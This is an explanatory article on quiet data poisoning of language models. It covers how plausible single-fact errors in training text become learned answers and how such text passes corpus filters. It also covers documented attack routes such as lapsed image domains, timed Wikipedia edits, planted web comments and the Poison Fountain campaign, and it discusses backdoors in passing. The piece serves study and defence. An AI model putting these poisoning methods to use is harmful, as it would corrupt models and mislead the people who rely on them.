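# Quiet data poisoning: how subtle errors in training text reach a language model's answers

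## What quiet data poisoning is

Quiet data poisoning is the corruption of a language model's training text by small, plausible errors that the model learns and repeats as correct. A language model is a program that writes by predicting how a passage continues. Most of what it states about medicine, accounting or programming comes from its training corpus, the text and code its developers trained it on. If the corpus often gives a wrong date for an event, the model tends to give the wrong date too, in the same fluent prose as everything else.

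The errors are ordinary and easy to miss. A health article might call the inability to sleep narcolepsy instead of insomnia. Narcolepsy is a different illness whose main symptom is daytime sleepiness, but both are sleep disorders, so a skimming reader will hardly notice. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) uses this pair as one of its sets of true and false answers. A guide for small companies might say that IFRS 15, an international accounting standard, requires a tenant to show most leases on its balance sheet. That rule belongs to IFRS 16, while IFRS 15 deals with revenue from customers. Because the rule is correct and the standard exists, an accountant who knows the rule has little reason to look up the number. In code, a loop that should add up every invoice in a list might stop one item early. The program runs without an error message, and stopping one short is correct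 in many other loops, such as those that compare each item with the next.

Automatic filters do not help much against these errors. Most are built to remove spam and toxic text, and as Churina and colleagues point out, their designers did not build them to recognise a plausible contradiction of an established fact. Language models can also check text, with mixed results. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes tests in which language models caught 9 of 12 absurd insertions in a set of documents but only 6 of 12 statements with a reversed meaning. The gap is only three items, and eight of the twelve absurdities used the same phrase, so the result is at most a hint that reversed meanings are harder to catch. Comparing the text with something outside it does expose such errors. The comparison can be with the standard itself, a test of the code on a list with a known total, or a knowledge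 graph, which is a database of facts stored as linked triplets such as drug, treats, disease.

### How a model takes in text

A model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it, so the penalty is 0.69 for a token predicted at 50% and 4.6 for one predicted at 1%. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so training on a sentence that wrongly ends in "narcolepsy" makes that word more probable after the preceding words, just as training on the correct sentence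 does for "insomnia".

Pretraining uses more text than anyone could read. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained their experimental models on 100 billion tokens, which was only about 5% of the public corpus they drew from.

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Fine-tuning on sample questions and good answers is part of what turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues note that developers often check these datasets by hand. Some developers also update a finished model through continued pretraining, which trains it to predict the next token in newly collected text. Pretraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so most experiments on altered facts corrupt a fine-tuning set or a continued-pretraining set instead. A dose of corrupted text that works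 in these experiments may not work in a full pretraining run.

To find out whether a model has learned an error, researchers usually ask it about the altered fact itself, which is called a direct probe. They may read the answer the model writes or compare the probabilities it assigns to two fixed answers. Churina and colleagues compare probabilities, using the difference log *p*(true answer) − log *p*(false answer). The difference is positive when the model assigns the true answer a higher probability, and negative when it assigns the false answer a higher one.

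### Three properties

Quiet poisoning has three defining properties: the error is plausible, it is local, and it takes effect without a trigger.

A plausible error matches correct text in its grammar, its tone and the kind of claim it makes, so only someone who knows or checks the fact can tell it is false. *Swallowing the Poison Pills* (Peng, Wu and Chen, 2025) gives a precise recipe for making such errors. The method is to treat a document as a list of factual elements, such as a date, a place and a name, and change exactly one while leaving the rest true. For example, an article on the chip company Nvidia keeps its founders and headquarters, but the founding year changes from 1993 to 1990. An auditor who compares the two versions sees near-duplicates.

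Local means that the corruption touches one fact or rule and leaves the model's other abilities mostly intact. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 250 altered samples about well-known subjects, its wrong answers about the altered facts rose by more than 23 percentage points. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, fell only from 68.3 to 67.1, so the exam alone would barely have revealed the damage. A local edit can still have wider effects, however. Churina and colleagues found some loss of commonsense reasoning in models trained on false facts, and in what researchers call emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on narrow flawed data, such as insecure code, leads to broadly harmful behaviour.

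Because there is no trigger, a plain question on the subject is enough to bring the error out. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) describes this condition, in which false content enters during training and later prompts contain no cue that activates it.

Researchers have no settled name for the combination. Zhang and colleagues call their version belief manipulation, and Peng's group uses the term poison pills. Broader terms are also used inconsistently. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 papers in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* and found that some use "stealthy" for poison that is hard to detect and others for poison that makes up little of the data. Some also use "poisoning" for attacks in which someone tampers with the training procedure and hands over a finished model, whereas quiet poisoning works only through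 the text.

### Backdoors, noise and false search results

Much of the research on poisoning deals with backdoors. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a trigger, a cue planted in training. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English and French models whose developers planted a harmless backdoor, which makes the model switch from English to French or German when it sees a sequence of three Latin words. Three of the four attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried were backdoors. One made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, and without the trigger its output was indistinguishable from a clean model's.

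Backdoors and quiet errors are hard to find for different reasons. A tester who does not know a backdoor's trigger may never set it off, however many questions they ask. A quiet error appears when anyone asks about the affected fact, but the tester has to think to ask about that fact among millions and has to know the correct answer. A backdoor does harm only when someone uses the trigger, whereas an error about a drug or a tax rule can reach every user who raises the subject.

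Other attacks aim to make a model worse at everything. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this availability poisoning. An early example was spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, which led spam filters to block genuine messages. Since the damage is general, ordinary performance scores usually reveal it. Another NIST category, targeted poisoning, changes a model's output on a few chosen cases. This is closer to quiet poisoning, although some of NIST's examples for text generators include a trigger word.

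Random noise does much less damage than a consistent error, which is the same wrong statement repeated across documents. Every large corpus has misprints and stray mistakes, and models cope with most of them because scattered errors contradict each other. If 200 documents each give a different wrong year for Nvidia's founding, their effects on the model's parameters largely cancel, but if all 200 give 1990, the effects add up. Peng and colleagues compared the two kinds of error in a fine-tuning experiment, with 200 corrupted samples diluted in 99 times as much clean text. On well-known topics, consistent single-fact errors raised the rate of wrong answers about a third more than random alterations did. On long-tail topics, which appear rarely in the corpus (Lattice Semiconductor, for example, a smaller chip maker than Nvidia), the margin was about two thirds.

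False text can also reach a model after training. Many chatbots search the web or a company's files when a user asks a question and add what they find to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker can therefore influence the answers without tampering with the training data. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) examines how anyone who can publish fabricated articles can push a model that forecasts events from the news towards a false conclusion, without access to the model, the search system or the user's question. NIST also distinguishes attackers who control training data from those who control material the model reads at run time. In 2020 Amazon opened an inquiry after its Alexa assistant gave antisemitic answers drawn from misleading websites, which Tian and Rizoiu classify as a problem of source selection.

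Deleting a web page stops a model from retrieving a falsehood on it, but does not correct a model already in use if training on the page has built the falsehood into its parameters. The same page can be a search result this week and training text for next year's model.

### Why intent does not change the mechanism

Security definitions of poisoning require an attacker. NIST describes poisoning as adversarial attacks at the training stage, and Fendley and colleagues define it in much the same way. An accidental mistake therefore falls outside the security term, but it affects training exactly as the same mistake would if planted, because the calculation described above uses only the tokens, not the writer's motives. Churina and colleagues make a similar point about the text used to refresh models, which mixes verified facts with speculation, honest error and coordinated misinformation.

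Some errors are hard to classify as accidental or deliberate. In January 2020, Facebook users claimed that police in the Australian state of New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists over that summer's bushfires. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and 24 of them had been charged over deliberately lit fires. Some people who shared the story may have misread the figures and others may have known it was wrong, but a model trained on the posts gets the same text either way.

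Intent does affect how effective the poison is. Someone who wants a model to learn a falsehood can word it the same way in every document, pick a topic on which the corpus has few true statements, and leave the surrounding facts correct. Accidental errors are usually scattered and tend to cancel out, but some are as consistent as a deliberate attack. A faulty conversion program can make the same mistake on every page it processes, and one wrong sentence in a popular reference work may be copied hundreds of times.

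### Dose as a count and as a share

The dose is the amount of corrupted text. Researchers state it as a count of documents or tokens, or as a share of the corpus, and the two can leave very different impressions. One million corrupted tokens sounds like a lot. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens it is

1,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000,000 = 0.00001 = 0.001%.

In a training corpus of 100 billion tokens, one million corrupted tokens make up 0.001%, or about 2,000 short articles of 500 tokens each. Researchers at the medical centre NYU Langone reported a greater risk of harmful medical answers when that share of the training data was corrupted. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, the same million would be only 0.0001%, so a share means little without the size of the corpus.

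Nor do all shares refer to a whole corpus. The experiments described so far measure their doses against quite different things:

| Study | Dose | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.1% in the main experiments | all 100 billion pretraining tokens, so 100 million corrupted ones |
| Churina and colleagues | 10% to 100% | a continued-pretraining set made up only of statements about the tested facts |
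| Peng and colleagues | up to 250 samples, or 1–2% when diluted | a fine-tuning set |
| Tian and Rizoiu | up to 1,000 statements | each altered fact separately |

A 50% dose in the second row means that half of a small, late batch of text on a few dozen facts was false, not half of everything the model ever read. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes (0.00016% of the tokens for the largest, according to Heise's *Data Poison in LLMs*). Applying this often-quoted result to altered facts would require further evidence, because a false date has to outweigh every true mention of the right one, whereas no other text in the corpus contradicts a made-up trigger.

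### Matched controls

Any further training changes a model, whether the new text is true or false. A model trained for long on a narrow set of statements tends to lose some of its earlier abilities, an effect known as forgetting. Researchers who compare a poisoned model only with the original cannot tell this loss from the effect of the false text. They can separate the two by also comparing the poisoned model with a matched control, which is a second model trained in the same way on true versions of the same text.

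Tian and Rizoiu show how much depends on it. They trained one copy of a 9-billion-parameter model on false statements about capital cities ("The capital of France is Berlin") and another on the same number of true ones, in the same positions and on the same schedule. They then gave both copies, and the original, the 14,042 questions of MMLU. The poisoned copy scored 4.39 points below the original, which looks like a serious loss of general ability. But the truthfully trained copy had dropped by 4.08 points itself:

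poisoned − original = (truthful − original) + (poisoned − truthful)
−4.39 = −4.08 + −0.31

Only the last term can be attributed to the falsehood, and its confidence interval (−0.86 to +0.24) includes zero. In a separate pair of runs on a statement about the spleen, the model trained on the falsehood scored 8.0 points lower than the original model and 0.21 points lower than the model trained on the truth. Without the truthful-training control, a reader would have concluded that a few false facts make a model worse at algebra.

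The same caution applies to the direct probe, if less strongly. Peng and colleagues' main result is the rise in wrong answers over the model's own error rate before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning itself may cause part of the rise. Their comparison with models trained on randomly altered text partly addresses this, because those models also had extra training, though on text with a different kind of error. Two models trained on the same true text from different random starting points will also disagree on some questions by chance. Tian and Rizoiu therefore train a second model on true text for their decision tests and count only the changes that exceed this disagreement.

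## How corrupted text gets into a training corpus

Most pretraining text comes from the web, and a false statement on a web page has to get through a series of automatic steps before any model trains on it. Commercial developers publish little about those steps, but *Olmo 3* (2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, gives the number of documents left after each step in building the web part of the Dolma 3 corpus. These figures are a fair guide to other open corpora because, according to *FLUX* (2026), most pipelines that start from the same web archive share one basic design, with filters for repetition, language and rough quality.

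### From web page to training set

Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of public web pages, grows with each new crawl. Dolma 3 draws on 104 of these crawls, up to the end of 2024. Some pages never enter the archive because their owners block crawlers. An error also stays out if someone corrects it before the crawler visits, but a later correction does not change the stored copy.

A program then extracts the text from each page's HTML, the code that describes the page to a browser, and discards menus and other clutter. It keeps a wrong number in a paragraph just as it keeps a right one. Extraction can also introduce errors. About 84 million documents in Dolma 3 are academic PDFs, which the developers converted to text mainly with a model that reads page images. If that model misreads a decimal point in a table of drug doses, a plausible false dose enters the corpus without anyone planting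 it. The developers excluded any document in which the model failed outright on more than one page in 250, but this filter doesn't catch pages that the model misread.

Simple rules remove the most documents, cutting the total from 252.6 billion web documents to 38.8 billion. They remove pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, very short and very long pages, pages with too many symbols or too few letters, repetitive pages, pages with common spam phrases, and pages in languages other than English. These rules don't catch a health article that mistakenly uses "narcolepsy" for "insomnia."

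Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, limits some consistent errors. The developers first deleted exact copies, which left 12.8 billion documents. This step leaves only one copy of a false article that a thousand sites carry word for word, but it doesn't remove pages that make the same false claim in different words.

A second pass removes near-copies, leaving 9.8 billion documents. From each group of near-copies, it keeps the document that the crawler collected most recently. An article with one altered date is a near-copy of the original, so the two are likely to land in the same group. If they do, and the crawler collected the altered version later, the pass deletes the correct one. A third pass cuts long passages that recur across pages, such as standard footers, and leaves 9.7 billion documents.

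A classifier, a small program that sorts text into categories, then scores each document for quality. It was trained on good examples that were mostly answers to questions and chatbot conversations, and on bad examples sampled from ordinary web text. The score therefore measures how much a page resembles a clear, helpful explanation. A confident explanation that puts the lease rule in the wrong accounting standard can still score high.

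Finally, the developers chose how much of each source to use. They repeated some sources, turning 137 billion tokens of code into 409 billion in the final mix, so the model trained on each code file, including any bugs, about three times on average. Wikipedia supplied only 0.04% of the tokens, from a March 2023 snapshot. A mistake that Wikipedia's editors fixed that April could still be in the training text of a model released at the end of 2025.

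### Expired domains and timed edits

An outsider who wants to corrupt a corpus usually cannot tell which pages will end up in it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two exceptions.

An attacker can corrupt a dataset of captioned images after it is published. Publishers distribute a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images later from whoever owns the addresses by then. Anyone can buy a domain name that its owner has let lapse. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports that, at 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two of the large public datasets. To see whether people still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought lapsed domains from ten of them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted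 more than 800 downloads that they could have altered, though they served only error messages. They also looked for signs of earlier attacks. In one dataset they found a single domain with a new owner and changed images, and it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

Developers who train on Wikipedia use snapshots that it publishes on a regular schedule. If a volunteer reverses an edit just after a snapshot, the edit stays in that snapshot for good. From 18 months of edit history, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who timed edits well could have left changes in 6.5% of English articles. About 32% of reversals took more than an hour. For 35 other languages, the median estimate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expect that Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker well below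 these rates.

Carlini and colleagues' estimate is less useful for quiet errors because it depends on how long editors take to reverse a bad edit, and so covers only edits that somebody noticed. A wrong standard number in a little-read article might stay up for months and appear in several snapshots without an attacker having to time the edit. The researchers proposed that Wikipedia delay each snapshot so that moderators can correct bad edits first, and estimated that lengthening the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. They concede that this may fail against changes that look valid to a human reviewer.

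The researchers recommended a cryptographic hash for each file in the image datasets. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Reviewers objected that the domain attack works only where such standard checks are absent. The researchers replied that this described every large dataset of the previous decade. Checking hashes also excludes images that have changed for harmless reasons. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the mismatches occurred because site owners had resized or re-saved the images.

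### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia is a tiny part of a modern corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied the ordinary web pages that supply most of it, many of which let strangers write on them. They built a method called HALFLIFE to estimate the chance that a comment aimed at a randomly chosen crawled page ends up in a training corpus. It multiplies three probabilities:

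A web page contributes a comment to the training corpus only if the page has comments (probability 0.034), extraction keeps the comment (0.719), and the page passes the filters (0.055). The probability of inclusion is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

For the first number, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comment sections on 3.4%. For the other two, they replaced comments in the archived copies with their own texts, about 37 words long on average, and ran Dolma 3's extraction program and filters on the result. They posted nothing on live sites. Extraction kept 71.9% of the comments. Of those pages, 28.8% passed the rules on length, symbols and repetition, 40.4% of the remainder passed the language rules, and 47.1% of what was left passed the quality classifier, so 5.5% passed all three filters. Deduplication made no difference.

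The filters removed most of these pages, but the planted text had little to do with it. Pages with their original comments passed at a rate of 7.2%, which Graf and colleagues report was not significantly different from the rate for pages with planted comments. In one test, a page passed every filter with a planted comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. The classifier scores the whole page, so one absurd sentence at the bottom barely changes the score.

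The 0.13% is probably too high for most attackers. It counts every page with a comment section, but in Graf and colleagues' breakdown of 372,883 such pages, only about 23% accepted comments without an account. If the attacker could comment only on those pages, the figure would fall to about 0.03%. Moderators and spam filters, which the calculation leaves out, would lower it further. Graf and colleagues also compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. This suggests that comments could reach more of a corpus's documents than Wikipedia contributes, but the comparison is loose because it assumes an attempt on every page in the crawl and counts a page with one false comment as equal to a whole encyclopedia article.

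A smaller experiment in the same work may matter more for quiet poisoning. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this step on several kinds of poison. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and a backdoor's trigger in 6.7%, but fluent claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. The rewriting model cleaned up odd-looking text but mostly kept the meaning, including false claims.

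The researchers found no route into a training corpus through advertising. They examined more than a million advertising slots in archived pages and found no text advertisements, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. Even when they loaded pages fully, the text extractor extracted no text written by an advertiser.

The same study also tested whether planted comments change a model. It trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on Dolma 3 web text, mixed with small amounts of text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. It then measured how often each model gave the higher probability to a statement favouring the planted rival. The largest model did so 52.5% of the time with no planted text, 63.7% when planted text made up 0.001% of tokens and 71.2% when it made up 0.01%. After fine-tuning as a chatbot, the same model was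 only two to three percentage points above its clean counterpart at every dose. These comparisons are matters of opinion, on which the corpus has no settled answer, so a well-documented fact should be harder to shift.

### "Stable" and "vulnerable" sources

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) rated the security of each part of The Pile, an older corpus than Dolma 3, before planting false medical articles in it. Dolma 3's developers did not rate their sources this way. Alber and colleagues asked which of The Pile's 22 parts a member of the public could corrupt if someone rebuilt the corpus today. They called a part stable if people check its content through peer review, expert verification, government vetting or something similarly rigorous, and vulnerable otherwise. Seven parts were vulnerable, including Common Crawl and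 the code site GitHub, and the other fifteen were stable.

Several of the choices are hard to reconcile with each other:

| Part of The Pile | Rating | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | stable | strong policing by volunteers, though vandalism of less popular articles may go unnoticed |
| Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | vulnerable | open and unregulated comments |
| Books3, books from a file-sharing library | stable | user votes, mostly invited members |
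| OpenWebText, pages linked on Reddit | vulnerable | no check on quality except Reddit votes |
| Scientific preprints | stable | moderators screen for offensive language, plagiarism and unscientific content |

Votes count as a safeguard for Books3 but not for OpenWebText. Stack Exchange has votes and volunteer moderators, and there is no obvious reason a wrong answer there should last longer than a wrong sentence in an obscure Wikipedia article. Preprint moderators don't check whether results are correct.

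Alber and colleagues do not class Wikipedia as vulnerable, though they mention its weakness and cite Carlini and colleagues on timed edits. Their rating is reasonable for crude vandalism, which editors tend to reverse quickly, but too generous for small errors on obscure topics. Reclassifying Wikipedia would add only about 1.5% of The Pile's text to the vulnerable portion, but the importance of that text is easy to underestimate because other websites copy Wikipedia and people trust it.

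A stable source can also be wrong without tampering. The Pile includes Project Gutenberg, a library of books published before 1919. Nobody can plant an error in those books now, as Alber and colleagues point out, but some of the medical advice in them is a century out of date.

### Poison Fountain

In January 2026 an anonymous group launched Poison Fountain, which asks website owners to feed faulty material to AI companies' crawlers. Futurism reported that owners hide links in their pages that lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of computer code with logic errors. Public information about the group comes from an anonymous source who spoke to the technology news site The Register. According to Red Hot Cyber, The Register reported that five people were involved, some of them at major companies.

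On the project's website, the group endorses the view of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and says it wants to damage such systems in response. The source told The Register that "what's left is weapons" because regulation is not enough now that the technology has spread around the world.

The finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor encouraged Poison Fountain's organisers, but it gives them little support because their code has no trigger and models also train on a great deal of code that works. One user says the code is also very different every time, so its errors should largely cancel out.

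Not all the errors are subtle. In a discussion titled *Poison Fountain*, opened by atomic128 on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter posted a code sample that calculates how large the Earth looks from a satellite. It gives the Earth's radius as 7,381 kilometres instead of about 6,371, and it subtracts the satellite's altitude instead of adding it. As the commenter pointed out, neither mistake is easy to spot at a glance. But with these numbers the function tries to take the arcsine of a number above 1, which is undefined, so anyone who ran the code would see it stop with an error.

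Hidden links are also a poor way to get corrupted code into training data. Dolma 3 and the coding model StarCoder2 both take most of their code from public software repositories rather than web pages, and a web page full of code has to pass the rules against too many symbols and too few letters. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) therefore collects Poison Fountain's output and tests whether it would pass StarCoder2's filters if someone uploaded it to public repositories. Another tool already automates such uploads. According to the paper, nobody had measured the output of such text and code tools before. About the effect on models, it says only that the poisoned documents may change a model once they enter its corpus. No published experiment has shown that Poison Fountain has made any model worse.

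Some site owners use the same material more as a penalty for scraping without permission than as a campaign against AI. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for a popular forum program, inserts the hidden links but by default also tells crawlers, in the site's robots.txt file, not to follow them. Only crawlers that ignore this instruction follow the links, so corpora built from crawlers that obey it should contain none of these sites' poisoned text.

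Poison Fountain is part of a larger movement. One Reddit group devoted to data poisoning has 46,000 followers, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The group's best-known success came in June 2026, when the search engine DuckDuckGo displayed an AI-written answer claiming that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, blames the error partly on the group's invented stories and partly on the software muddling its sources. The false claim came through live search results, so it doesn't show that the group has changed what any model learned in training.

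Critics object that poisoning would harm the wrong people. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that large AI companies filter their data heavily, while the models that hospitals, banks and government agencies use often learn from narrower datasets with fewer security checks. *'Otrovat ćemo vam modele'*, from the Croatian news site 24sata, adds that poisoning would also harm everyone who relies on search and automatic summaries. On Hacker News, one commenter asked what happens if someone takes medical advice from a damaged model and dies, and another suspected that poisoning would only entrench the largest firms. Supporters answered that relying on a model for such advice is already unsafe, that people should trust these systems less, and that every delay gives more time to stop AI altogether.

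In their replies, the supporters don't address who gets hurt. If filters remove the faulty code, the big companies spend a little effort and nobody is harmed. If some of it gets through, that is more likely to happen where filtering is weakest, which is probably not at the companies the organisers want to stop.

### The separate route into fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data mostly bypasses the web filters. Developers download shared datasets, pay contractors to write sample answers, or use their own organisation's documents. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, for example, describes clinical models that researchers trained on hospital records with the patients' identities removed. Because training is expensive, researchers tend to share the finished models, so an error in one hospital's records can reach colleagues elsewhere who have never seen those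 records.

The sets are small enough for people to read, and Zhang and colleagues noted that developers often do. Readers will catch gibberish, spam and rude answers, but they will miss a wrong dose or a wrong accounting standard if they don't know the subject. Contractors who write or review thousands of answers on many subjects can't know every subject.

Each mistake also makes up a larger share of a small dataset. One faulty example in a set of 10,000 is 0.01% of the documents. An attacker would need 387,000 faulty documents to reach the same share of Dolma 3's final mix, which has 3.87 billion documents.

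A company that fine-tunes an assistant on its internal manuals may include one written before a tax or accounting rule changed. The manual is genuine and was correct when written, so checking where each document came from would not catch the problem.

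## How a repeated error becomes something the model has learned

Once a false sentence has passed the filters, its effect depends mostly on what else the corpus contains on the same point. The right and wrong answers appear in separate documents, with nothing to mark either as a mistake, and training adjusts the model towards both. An idealised case with a single rare word roughly shows how the two balance.

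### A rare word in fifty documents

Dysgeusia is a disorder of taste. Suppose only 50 documents in a corpus define it, all in a sentence that begins "Dysgeusia is a disorder of". The next word is "taste" in 40 of them and "smell" in the other 10, perhaps because ten websites copied the same error from one health page.

During training the model incurs a penalty of −log *p* for each token. If it gives "taste" the probability *p* and "smell" the probability *q*, its total penalty on these words is

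−40 log *p* − 10 log *q*, where *p* + *q* = 1.

The total is lowest, at 25.0, when 40/*p* = 10/*q*, which means *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2. A model that gave "taste" 99% would be more accurate, but its penalty would be 46.5, because each of the ten sentences about smell would add 4.6. Training therefore moves the model towards the proportions in the text, even when some of the text is wrong.

If the ten faulty documents instead each have a different wrong word, such as "smell", "hearing" or "balance", the model gets the lowest penalty by giving "taste" 80% and each wrong word 2%. The wrong words still total 20% of the probability, but each is far less likely than the right one.

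| Documents that define the word | Right answer | Most probable wrong answer | All wrong answers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 correct, 10 with the same error | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 40 correct, 10 with different errors | 80% | 2% | 20% |
| 20 correct, 30 with the same error | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 20 correct, 30 with different errors | 40% | 2% | 60% |

The answer a user sees also depends on how the chatbot picks its words. If it always picks the most probable word, it answers "taste" in every row except the third. If it draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities, as many chatbots roughly do, one user in five in the first row reads that dysgeusia affects smell. In the last row, "taste" is still twenty times as probable as any other answer, even though the correct documents are a minority.

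### Where real models depart from counting

A real model has to predict the whole corpus with one set of parameters rather than keep a tally for each sentence, so an error that follows a pattern is easier to learn than one that doesn't. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using small models trained from scratch. Each of 5,000 maths problems appeared in the corpus once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only counted would give the correct solution a probability of 50%.

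When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a 59.0% probability relative to all the wrong solutions that the error-making program could have produced. When all the errors followed one false rule, the figure was 48.8%, or 49.3% after Krestnikov adjusted for the false solutions being slightly shorter. The model therefore modestly favored the truth only when the errors were random. The three smaller models in that experiment did not favor it in either case.

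Outnumbering the correct solutions had quite different effects depending on whether the errors varied or followed a single rule. With four different wrong solutions for each correct one, correct solutions made up 20% of the total, but the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a probability of 36.1%. When a single false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, models gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs, and at 80% this rose to 90% of pairs. Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose by replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs according to a fixed scheme in which every "France" became "Japan". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs gave the original the higher probability in 46–49% of pairs, which is about chance.

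Correct solutions came out ahead of one false rule, at 55.6%. That rule made only the first multiplication in each solution wrong, and Krestnikov has no explanation for the exception. The experiments mostly use school mathematics and models of up to about 3 billion parameters, so they support the pattern in the table better than any exact percentage.

The effect of an error also depends on when the model sees it, which the table does not show. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments inside a single training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. Right after the model trained on a batch of text, the probability it gave to that text jumped, and much of the gain then faded as training went on. When they planted answers to test questions in the training text, repeating them four times raised the model's score by about one percentage point,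 and repeating them 144 times raised it by 19. Noise they added to the text as a marker was easier to detect if it came late in the run. Ten copies of an error near the end of training should therefore have more effect than ten copies near the start, and errors in the updates that developers add to a finished model should be a particular risk.

The kind of text an error appears in probably matters too. Krestnikov cites work in which models trained on conflicting statements tended to follow the more formal and better-written ones. If so, ten encyclopaedia-style articles with the wrong definition of dysgeusia might outweigh forty forum posts with the right one.

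*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues mathematically that the training objective would produce errors even from an error-free corpus. In one of its examples, a leading open model was asked the same question three times and gave three different wrong dates, although the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew it. The variation suggests that the model had learned no particular date, since a model that had learned a consistent error would tend to repeat it. Tian and Rizoiu caution, however, that false answers alone do not show that anyone poisoned the model.

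### The "poison pill" analysis

Peng and colleagues explain the strength of consistent errors by looking at the model's parameters. They identify three properties of what they call poison pills. Locality means that each document changes one factual element and leaves the rest true. Homogeneity means that every document changes that element in the same way. Consistency means that the altered version appears everywhere the element is mentioned.

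Their analysis treats part of a language model as a lookup table. A vector, which is a list of numbers, stands for the subject of a question, such as Nvidia's founding year, and they call it the key, *k*. Another vector, the value *v*, stands for the answer. A matrix of parameters *W* turns the key into the answer, so that *Wk* is what the table currently returns. If a corrupted document pairs the key k_b with the false value v_b, one step of training changes the matrix by

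δW = γ(v_b − Wk_b)k_bᵀ,

where γ is the step size. The bracket is the gap between the planted answer and the current one. Multiplying the change by the same key shows how far the table's answer moves:

δWk_b = γ‖k_b‖²(v_b − Wk_b).

Each document moves the answer straight towards the planted value by a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. If that fraction were one tenth, ten identical documents would close 65% of the gap and 22 would close 90%. For a different key *k′*, the answer moves by the same gap multiplied by γ(k_b · k′), which is close to zero when the two keys have little in common. A false founding year for Nvidia should therefore barely change what the model produces about pandas, but it may change what the model produces about related companies.

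Peng and colleagues argue that scattered errors pull in unrelated directions and that their updates average out to about zero. The average is near zero only if the wrong values are spread evenly around the table's current answer. If the wrong values themselves average to zero, the average update is −γ‖k‖²Wk, which shrinks the current answer. Scattered errors then teach the model no particular wrong answer but still make the correct one less likely, just as the ten disagreeing documents took 20% of the probability from "taste".

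The derivation is an illustration and rests on strong assumptions. It covers only one layer and uses a squared-error penalty instead of −log *p*. It takes plain steps down the slope, whereas developers normally use optimisers that rescale each step. It gives every corrupted document the same key, although a news story and a forum post about Nvidia would produce somewhat different ones. It also leaves out the clean documents that would pull the answer back between one corrupted document and the next.

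### What 200 altered samples did

To test the idea, Peng and colleagues chose ten pairs of topics. Each pair had a well-known topic and a little-known one from the same field, judged by Google searches and Wikipedia page views. They collected true articles, altered one detail in each, reworded the results, and turned them into questions and answers. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and asked it repeatedly about the altered facts. They measured the effect by subtracting the share of wrong answers before fine-tuning from the share after.

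With 200 altered samples, wrong answers rose by 34.9 percentage points on well-known topics and 53.6 points on long-tail ones. The researchers estimate that an attacker needs about 40% fewer samples to do the same damage on a long-tail topic. This fits the fifty-document example, in which a few wrong mentions are enough for the model to learn the error because the term has few correct ones.

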